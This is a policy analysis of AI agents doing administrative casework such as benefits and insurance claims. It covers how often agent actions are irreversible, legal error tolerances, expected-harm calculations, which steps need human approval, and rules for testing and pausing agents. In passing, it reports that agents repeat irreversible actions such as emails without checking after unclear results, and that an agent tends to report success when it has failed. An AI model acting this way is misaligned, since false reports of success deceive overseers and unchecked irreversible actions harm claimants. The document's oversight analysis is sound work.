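Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by agents running on its models and found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Even at that low rate, a case with 40 calls would have about a 27% chance of containing at least one irreversible call if such calls were spread at random. Administrative cases probably contain more than average because most end in a submission, a payment or a letter. Nearly half of the sample was software work, where changes are often easy to undo. Claude classified the calls from the context of single calls, and some of them may have come from tests.

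Waghmare and Sufi counted the tools that agents can use, regardless of how often agents use them. They put 21.5% of 536 tools in their least reversible class, which is 57% of the tools that change anything. The ratings are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, he kept 75 and changed 67 to harder to reverse. The two studies are compatible because an agent may read records hundreds of times for every letter it sends.

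Li found no sign that agents take more care when an action is irreversible. After an unclear result, agents repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. An office that wants extra care at these steps should build it into the harness.

The table below grades common administrative errors by how much of the harm someone can undo. The grades are judgements, and they apply only if someone notices the error in time.

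| Error | Grade | Who can undo it | By when | Cost or lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry in a draft or case file | Easy | The agent, the harness or staff | Before submission | Minutes of work |
| Wrong note in a patient's chart | Easy at first | Clinic staff | Before someone relies on it | Staff time, and possible harm if a clinician acts on it |
| Incomplete authorization request | Moderate | The clinic, with the insurer's cooperation | Before the patient needs the care | Extra work and a delay |
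| Wrong tax return | Moderate | The taxpayer, with an amended return | Usually within three years for a refund | Preparation time, and possibly interest or a penalty |
| Duplicate payment or overpayment | Moderate to hard | The payer, with the recipient's cooperation | Ideally before the recipient spends it | A loss for the payer or a debt for the recipient |
| Underpaid benefit | Partial | The benefits office | While the claim is open to appeal or review | A back payment restores the money but not what the person went without |
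| Wrongful cut to a veteran's disability pay | Partial | The Department of Veterans Affairs | Ideally within the 60-day notice period | Lost income until the department restores it |
| Wrongful denial of disability benefits | Partial | A Social Security examiner or judge | The claimant has 60 days to request reconsideration | About eight months for reconsideration, and over nine more for a hearing |
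| Wrongful denial of urgent care | Partial or impossible | The insurer | Before the patient's condition worsens | Possibly permanent damage to health |
| Medical records sent to the wrong party | Impossible once someone reads them | The recipient can delete the copy | Before anyone opens it | A permanent loss of privacy |

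## Setting an acceptable error rate

An office that knows how often its agent makes mistakes, and how many of them it can undo, still has to decide what error rate to accept. The US and EU rules on AI in public benefits don't set a limit, so the office has to be able to defend the one it chooses.

### What counts as good enough

A common standard is that an agent should make no more errors than the staff who would otherwise do the work. An office that tolerates mistakes in 5% of its staff's cases would make more wrong decisions if it rejected an agent that errs in 4%. The 2025 memorandum on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, comes close to this view. It requires an agency to describe the expected benefit of AI compared with its existing processes before relying on it for important decisions.

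The memorandum rightly doesn't treat matching those processes as sufficient. An error count doesn't show how many errors are later reversed. The human error rate can also be too high to be a good standard. Inspectors estimate that about three-quarters of decisions on veterans who can't work contain an error.

Others want the agent to make clearly fewer errors than people do. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it must be. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may still help someone who checks its output, but is unacceptable where its output is final. Two further arguments for this stricter standard are that one defect in an agent can repeat across thousands of cases, and that responsibility is harder to assign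 when the office, the software supplier and the model's developer can each blame the others.

The argument about blame is the weaker of the two, because an office can settle responsibility in advance. OMB requires a named person to sign for the risk before a federal agency deploys such a system. The Princeton response cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian ruling that held an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Repeated errors are a danger, but a lower average error rate doesn't prevent them. Requiring a margin also means that staff go on making more errors than the current agent would while the office waits for a better one.

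A third approach is to minimise total harm, including the harm of delay. Engineers already work this way. The Princeton response points to IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that sets stricter limits on failure where the consequences are worse. US constitutional law has a looser version in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government had stopped, argued that it owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

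- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

The Court ruled against Eldridge, partly because he could have a hearing later and receive back payments if he won, although that process took more than a year. The parties had offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The Court considered these figures relevant but not decisive. Its test therefore gives people a right to a fair procedure without setting a maximum error rate.

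The main objection to minimising total harm is that small gains for many people can outweigh serious losses for a few. That is a reason to hold some duties to a fixed standard regardless of the average outcome. Congress has done this with notices to veterans, which must summarise the evidence, identify findings in the claimant's favour and explain any reason for denial. VA OIG found no exception for automated claims in the law or the department's manual.

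A fixed standard can itself do harm if the office enforces it by stopping payments. Halting the survivor benefits software until every letter was perfect would have made eligible families wait. Paying them and sending corrected letters would have been better.

The most defensible policy is to minimise total harm while meeting a short list of duties in every case, however good the average result. The human error rate is then a baseline in the calculation, but it doesn't determine the acceptable error rate by itself.

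### Official tolerances for error

Governments already tolerate some error in their staff's work, and some have set numerical thresholds for it. The broadest US standard is the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments* (2026), a programme counts as risky if its improper payments may exceed $100 million, or may exceed both $10 million and 1.5% of its spending. The agency must then publish an estimate of the errors, a plan to correct them and targets for reducing them.

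An error rate of 10% or more puts the agency out of compliance, but the consequences are mostly reporting requirements. The agency must send Congress a plan, and after three years it must propose changes to the law. Nineteen programmes were above 10% in the 2025 fiscal year. The Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements low wages, has had a reported rate of at least 23% every year for 21 years. Because the 10% threshold is a reporting rule, an AI vendor would be wrong to cite it as the government's standard for an acceptable error rate.

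The penalties in food benefits (SNAP) are much heavier. The federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefits themselves. Under a 2025 law, a state's share will depend on its payment error rate, as Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, set out:

| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state must pay |
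|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The charges are due to start in October 2027. States with an error rate of at least 13.33% in the 2025 or 2026 fiscal year get a temporary delay, so a state at 14% could at first pay nothing while one at 12% pays the maximum. Congressional negotiators released a draft farm bill on December 6, 2026 that would postpone the charges until fiscal year 2030, according to Times Republican's *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance* (2026). The House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, opposes the delay.

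AEI's *SNAP's New Cost-Share Requirement Is a Blunt but Necessary Tool* (2026) defends the penalties, noting that the national error rate averaged 6.6% in the three years before the pandemic and is now 10.62%. States that pay nothing towards benefits have little financial reason to get them right. But the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026) objects that the law would have states put payment accuracy above everything else, and wrongful refusals don't count towards the rate.

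Bauer and Schanzenbach's main criticism is that the rates are based on small samples of cases, with a typical standard error of about 1.1 percentage points on a state's rate. A state with a true rate of 7%, in the middle of its band, would therefore have roughly a 36% chance of being placed in the wrong band by chance. An older SNAP penalty, still in force, allows for this by applying only if the lower end of a state's 95% confidence interval exceeds 105% of the national rate two years in a row.

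An error tolerance set in law can also go unenforced. Paragon Health Institute's *Why CMS Improper Payment Rate Can't Be Trusted* (2026) describes a rule that denies states federal money for erroneous payments above a 3% error rate in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Congress's auditors noted in 2020 that the government hadn't enforced the rule for decades.

Federal disability claims offer a better model for judging an agent. State agencies make the first decision on these claims, and the Social Security Administration's *Performance accuracy standard* sets a target of 97% accuracy and a minimum of 90.6%. A case counts as an error if the file lacks medical evidence it should contain, even when that evidence wouldn't change the result. At the target, 99% of decisions would be right, so about two-thirds of the errors would not affect the outcome. The administration's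 *Standards of performance* allows the federal government to take over the work of an agency that repeatedly falls below the minimum over several quarters, after notice and a chance for a hearing.

This scheme separates the accuracy an office aims for from the level at which it must hand over the work. It also counts missing evidence, which agents handle badly. But the 90.6% minimum applies to a whole agency, and a person wrongly refused in a state that meets it still has to appeal.

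### Rules written for AI

OMB's memorandum presumes that AI is "high-impact" when a federal agency uses it as a principal basis for deciding who gets or keeps benefits. The agency must test the system under realistic conditions, have the assessment of its effects reviewed by someone who didn't develop it, and monitor it in use. People affected must have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. The agency must safely discontinue any use that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements in some circumstances, and small pilots are exempt.

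The memorandum doesn't cover systems that only follow rules written by people. It might therefore only partly cover software like the department's survivor benefits system, even though that system's flawed rules affected thousands of decisions.

These rules still apply to a system when an employee merely clicks "approve" on its output. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the federal government's personnel office (OPM), says that AI generally isn't the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. A benefits office could sensibly require the same of its reviewers.

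The EU's AI Act also treats these uses as high-risk. Its high-risk list includes systems that determine whether authorities grant, deny, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and declare that level in the instructions for use. These duties aren't yet in force. An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* shows that the high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, but a private insurer's agent that only decides authorization requests may not be covered.

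| Standard | Limit | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Federal improper payment law | 1.5% and $10 million, or $100 million | Triggers reporting and reduction targets |
| Federal improper payment law | 10% | Makes the agency non-compliant and triggers further reports |
| SNAP cost-sharing | 6%, 8% and 10% | Penalises states, from October 2027 unless Congress delays it |
| Medicaid error limit | 3% | Allows a penalty that the government has long left unused |
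| State disability agencies, target | 97% accuracy | Sets a goal |
| State disability agencies, minimum | 90.6% accuracy | Can lead to a federal takeover |
| *Mathews v. Eldridge* | None | Protects individuals' right to a fair procedure |
| Notice law for veterans | None, applies to every decision | Protects individuals |
| OMB memorandum | None | Protects individuals through testing, human review and appeal |
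| EU AI Act | "Appropriate" accuracy | Will protect individuals through duties on developers and users |

The numerical limits are mostly used to protect public money or evaluate whole agencies, and the rules that protect individuals don't specify an acceptable number of errors. An office can't directly convert any of these limits or rules into an error rate for its agent.

### Calculating expected harm

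An organization that processes claims can work out how much harm its staff cause and require the agent to cause less. The calculation needs five quantities: the number of claims *N*, the error rate *q*, the share of errors *r* that someone finds and reverses in time, the average cost *c* of a reversed error, and the average cost *C* of an error that is not reversed in time.

Expected harm = *N* × *q* × [*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *C*]

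The part in square brackets is the average cost of an error. The reversal rate *r* is the share of errors that people find and can undo. If people find half of an agent's errors and can undo 80% of those, *r* is 40%.

Take an invented office that decides 10,000 claims a year. A reversed error costs $300 in staff time and inconvenience, and an unreversed one costs $5,000. Staff make more errors than the agent, but more of their errors get reversed:

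| | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 3% |
| Errors | 500 | 300 |
| Errors reversed | 400 (80%) | 120 (40%) |
| Errors that stand | 100 | 180 |
| Cost of reversed errors | $120,000 | $36,000 |
| Cost of errors that stand | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Total harm | $620,000 | $936,000 |

The agent makes 40% fewer errors and does 51% more harm. Its average error costs $3,120, compared with $1,240 for staff. To do no more harm than staff, it would need an error rate of

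$620,000 / (10,000 × $3,120) ≈ 2.0%

To spoil no more than about 2% of claims, an agent working through 40 independent steps needs an error rate of about 0.05% per step, or one error in 2,000 steps. If only 15 of the 40 steps can spoil a claim, about 0.13% per step is enough.

Nobody has measured reversal rates for agents' errors in casework, so the gap between 80% and 40% is an assumption. The assumption is plausible because a caseworker who knows the claim may spot a mistake when the claimant phones, while an agent tends to report success even when it has failed. But the gap could go the other way if one faulty instruction causes most of an agent's errors and the office has kept good records, because the office can then reopen all the affected claims at once.

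### Which assumptions matter most

The agent's reversal rate has a large effect on the error rate the office can accept. The table keeps everything about the staff the same:

| Share of the agent's errors reversed | Break-even error rate per claim | Break-even error rate per step, over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.24% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 1.53% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 1.99% | 0.05% |
| 60% | 2.84% | 0.07% |
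| 80% | 5.00% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 8.05% | 0.21% |

An agent with a 3% error rate would break even if people reversed 62% of its errors. Better notices and follow-up checks could therefore help an office as much as cutting the agent's error rate by a third.

The break-even error rate depends more on the cost of an unreversed error when that cost is low. Raising the cost from $5,000 to $20,000 lowers the break-even rate only from 2.0% to 1.75%. The rate can't fall below 1.67%, because at that rate the agent and the staff each leave 100 errors unreversed. But if an unreversed error costs less than $1,050, even the agent with the 3% error rate does less harm than staff. The same agent might therefore be acceptable for small refunds but not for disability claims.

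The Princeton response sets a bar of 99.9% for high-stakes autonomous work, which is much stricter than these break-even rates. In the invented office, an agent with a 0.1% error rate would cause at most $50,000 of harm a year even if nobody reversed any of its errors, less than a tenth of the harm staff cause. Demanding 99.9% here would rule out many agents that would leave claimants better off.

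But expected harm is an average, so it can be low even when there is a small chance of disaster. Suppose an agent errs in 1% of claims in a normal year, but each year there is a 3% chance that a shared defect causes errors in another 30% of claims. Its long-run error rate is 1.9%, just below the break-even rate. At $3,120 per error, it causes about $312,000 of harm in a normal year and $9.7 million in a bad one, more than 15 times as much as staff cause.

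Requiring the agent to beat staff by a wider margin wouldn't prevent this kind of failure, because the office could test the agent for years without seeing the defect. Releasing decisions in batches would limit the damage. If the defect affects 30% of decisions and a reviewer checks ten at random from each batch of 500, the chance that none of the ten has the defect is 0.7¹⁰, or under 3%. The reviewer must also recognise the error, and one who does so only a third of the time would miss it in about 35% of batches.

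### Adding the cost of delay

Slow decisions also harm people. If staff take 20 days longer than the agent, and each extra day costs the average claimant $2, the delay adds 10,000 × 20 × $2, or $400,000, to the harm from staff decisions. That brings the staff total to $1.02 million, so the agent with the 3% error rate now causes less harm, at $936,000.

The answer depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a day of waiting. The agent's speed has to be worth $31.60 per claim to make up for its errors, which means saving about 16 days at $2 a day. A day's wait may cost a family that can't buy food far more than $2, and cost someone who is owed a small refund almost nothing. Waiting also does little harm to people who turn out not to qualify.

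The sum does not show the change in who bears the harm. Thousands of people get their decision sooner, but 80 more people are left with an uncorrected error. Savings in staff costs raise the same problem, because the office keeps the money while claimants bear the errors. An office that counts those savings should spend some of them on finding and reversing mistakes.

Safeguards that delay decisions also cost claimants money. Holding every decision for one day would cost them $20,000 at the same rate, which is worthwhile if the hold prevents more than four unreversed errors a year. A month's hold would cost $600,000, about as much as all the harm from staff errors.

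### Separate limits for denials and overpayments

A single limit on total errors can reward an office for refusing people. Suppose an agent decides 10,000 claims. It wrongly denies 100 eligible people and wrongly pays 200 ineligible ones, for an error rate of 3%. The office then tells it to refuse doubtful claims. Wrongful denials rise to 150 and wrongful payments fall to 50, so the error rate falls to 2%.

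If, after allowing for reversals, each wrongful denial costs $8,000 and each wrongful payment $2,000, meeting the 2% limit has raised the total harm from $1.2 million to $1.3 million.

The office could prevent this by setting separate limits, requiring the agent to do no worse than staff on wrongful denials and no worse on overpayments. Underpayments should count toward the limit on wrongful denials, since both leave claimants with less than the law entitles them to.

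The error rate also depends on the denominator. The 150 wrongful denials are 1.5% of all claims and 1.9% of eligible claimants. But the agent sends only 2,100 denials, so about one denial letter in 14 is wrong. The office should publish this figure, because people who receive a denial letter can use it to judge how likely the letter is to be wrong.

### Which steps need approval

An organization can use the same arithmetic to decide where a reviewer is worth the money. A review saves money if the agent's error rate, multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate and the average cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the review. With a 3% error rate, a one-third catch rate and an average error cost of $3,120, each review prevents an average of about $31 in error costs. The review itself costs $5 if it takes seven and a half minutes and staff time costs $40 an hour.

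The same review would save 20 cents on a filing note that costs $20 to correct. At these rates, review is worthwhile only where an error costs more than $500 on average.

Reviewing every claim would lower the agent's final error rate from 3% to 2% and its total harm to $624,000, almost the same as the total for staff. This estimate is slightly optimistic because reviewers probably catch the most obvious errors, and people would be less likely to find and reverse the ones that remain.

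These rules would suit the invented office, although the law may require stricter ones:

| Step | Who may complete it |
|---|---|
| Reading records, finding policies, drafting forms and letters | The agent alone |
| Asking for a missing document | The agent alone, but only from people the claimant has authorized it to contact |
| Submitting a request to another organisation | The agent alone if a separate check finds evidence for every requirement, otherwise a person |
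| Granting a claim or making a payment | The agent alone up to a set amount, with staff reviewing a random sample |
| Denying a claim, cutting or ending a benefit, or demanding repayment | A person who has read the evidence |
| Sending a decision letter | The agent, after software confirms that every legally required item is present |
| Giving consent or making a declaration for someone | Only that person or their legal representative |

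Letting the agent grant claims but not deny them protects claimants but leads to more overpayments. It may also conflict with policy. VA OIG notes that a 2022 law required the Department of Veterans Affairs to plan its technology around the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end", with staff continuing to approve claims. It found that the department's plan hadn't fully explained to Congress that its survivor benefits software grants claims without human involvement.

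Software can check that a denial letter includes a reason and instructions for appealing, but not that the reason is true. The person who approves the denial therefore has to compare the reason with the evidence, which takes longer than checking the letter's form.

### How many test cases to require

Before the agent acts alone, the office needs evidence that its error rate is below the break-even rate. Under the rule of three, a limit of 2.0% requires about 150 test claims with no errors, but a good agent would often fail that test by chance. If the test instead allows up to ten errors in about 850 claims, an agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 76% of the time, while an agent at the 2.0% limit would pass only 5% of the time. The larger test is worth the extra work if the office would otherwise reject a good agent.

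The office can't measure the reversal rate from closed files, because the rate depends on what claimants and staff do after a decision. Until the office has measured it, the cautious assumption is that nobody will reverse any of the agent's errors. The limit then falls to 1.24%, and showing that the agent meets it takes about 240 claims without an error.

The office should test the agent separately on each kind of decision it will make alone, and on incomplete claims. For duties with a fixed standard, such as including appeal rights in a denial letter, the office should correct the cause of any failure and test again, even if the agent's average performance is good.

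An office deciding whether to let an agent act should use the upper end of the confidence interval for the agent's error rate, because claimants bear the harm if the estimate is too low. SNAP's older penalty uses the lower end, which gives states the benefit of the doubt and is fair when the government wants to fine someone.

### When to stop

An agent that passes can still get worse, for example after a supplier updates the model. Suppose staff fully review 100 random decisions each week and pause the agent if five or more are wrong. They would pause an agent with a steady 1% error rate about once every five and a half years. If its error rate jumped to 10%, they would have a 98% chance of pausing it in the first week.

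A smaller rise is harder to spot. At a 3% error rate, the alarm has only an 18% chance of going off each week, so the agent would typically carry on for more than a month. If the office also stopped the agent whenever it reached 26 errors in 1,300 reviewed decisions over 13 weeks, which is the 2.0% break-even rate, it would almost always catch an agent at 3% and hardly ever stop one at 1%. These figures assume that reviewers find every error. If they find only half, the office has to halve the limits, which brings more false alarms.

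Some events justify a pause after one or two cases, without waiting for a rate:

- The agent sends personal records to someone who has no right to them.
- A denial goes out without a reason or instructions for appealing.
- Two unrelated claims contain the same unexplained mistake, which suggests a shared defect.
- The law, the insurer's policy, the model or an important form changes, and nobody has retested the agent.

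The office should pause only the affected work, since stopping everything would delay people whose claims are unrelated to the fault. It should also hold outgoing decisions, find earlier cases that the same fault could have affected, and reopen them without waiting for appeals. The agent can resume after it passes a new test that includes those cases.

A stopping rule also requires people who can take over the work. At 10,000 claims a year, a two-week pause leaves about 400 claims waiting. An office that has let its experienced caseworkers go can't clear them, and will be under pressure to restart the agent before anyone has found the fault.
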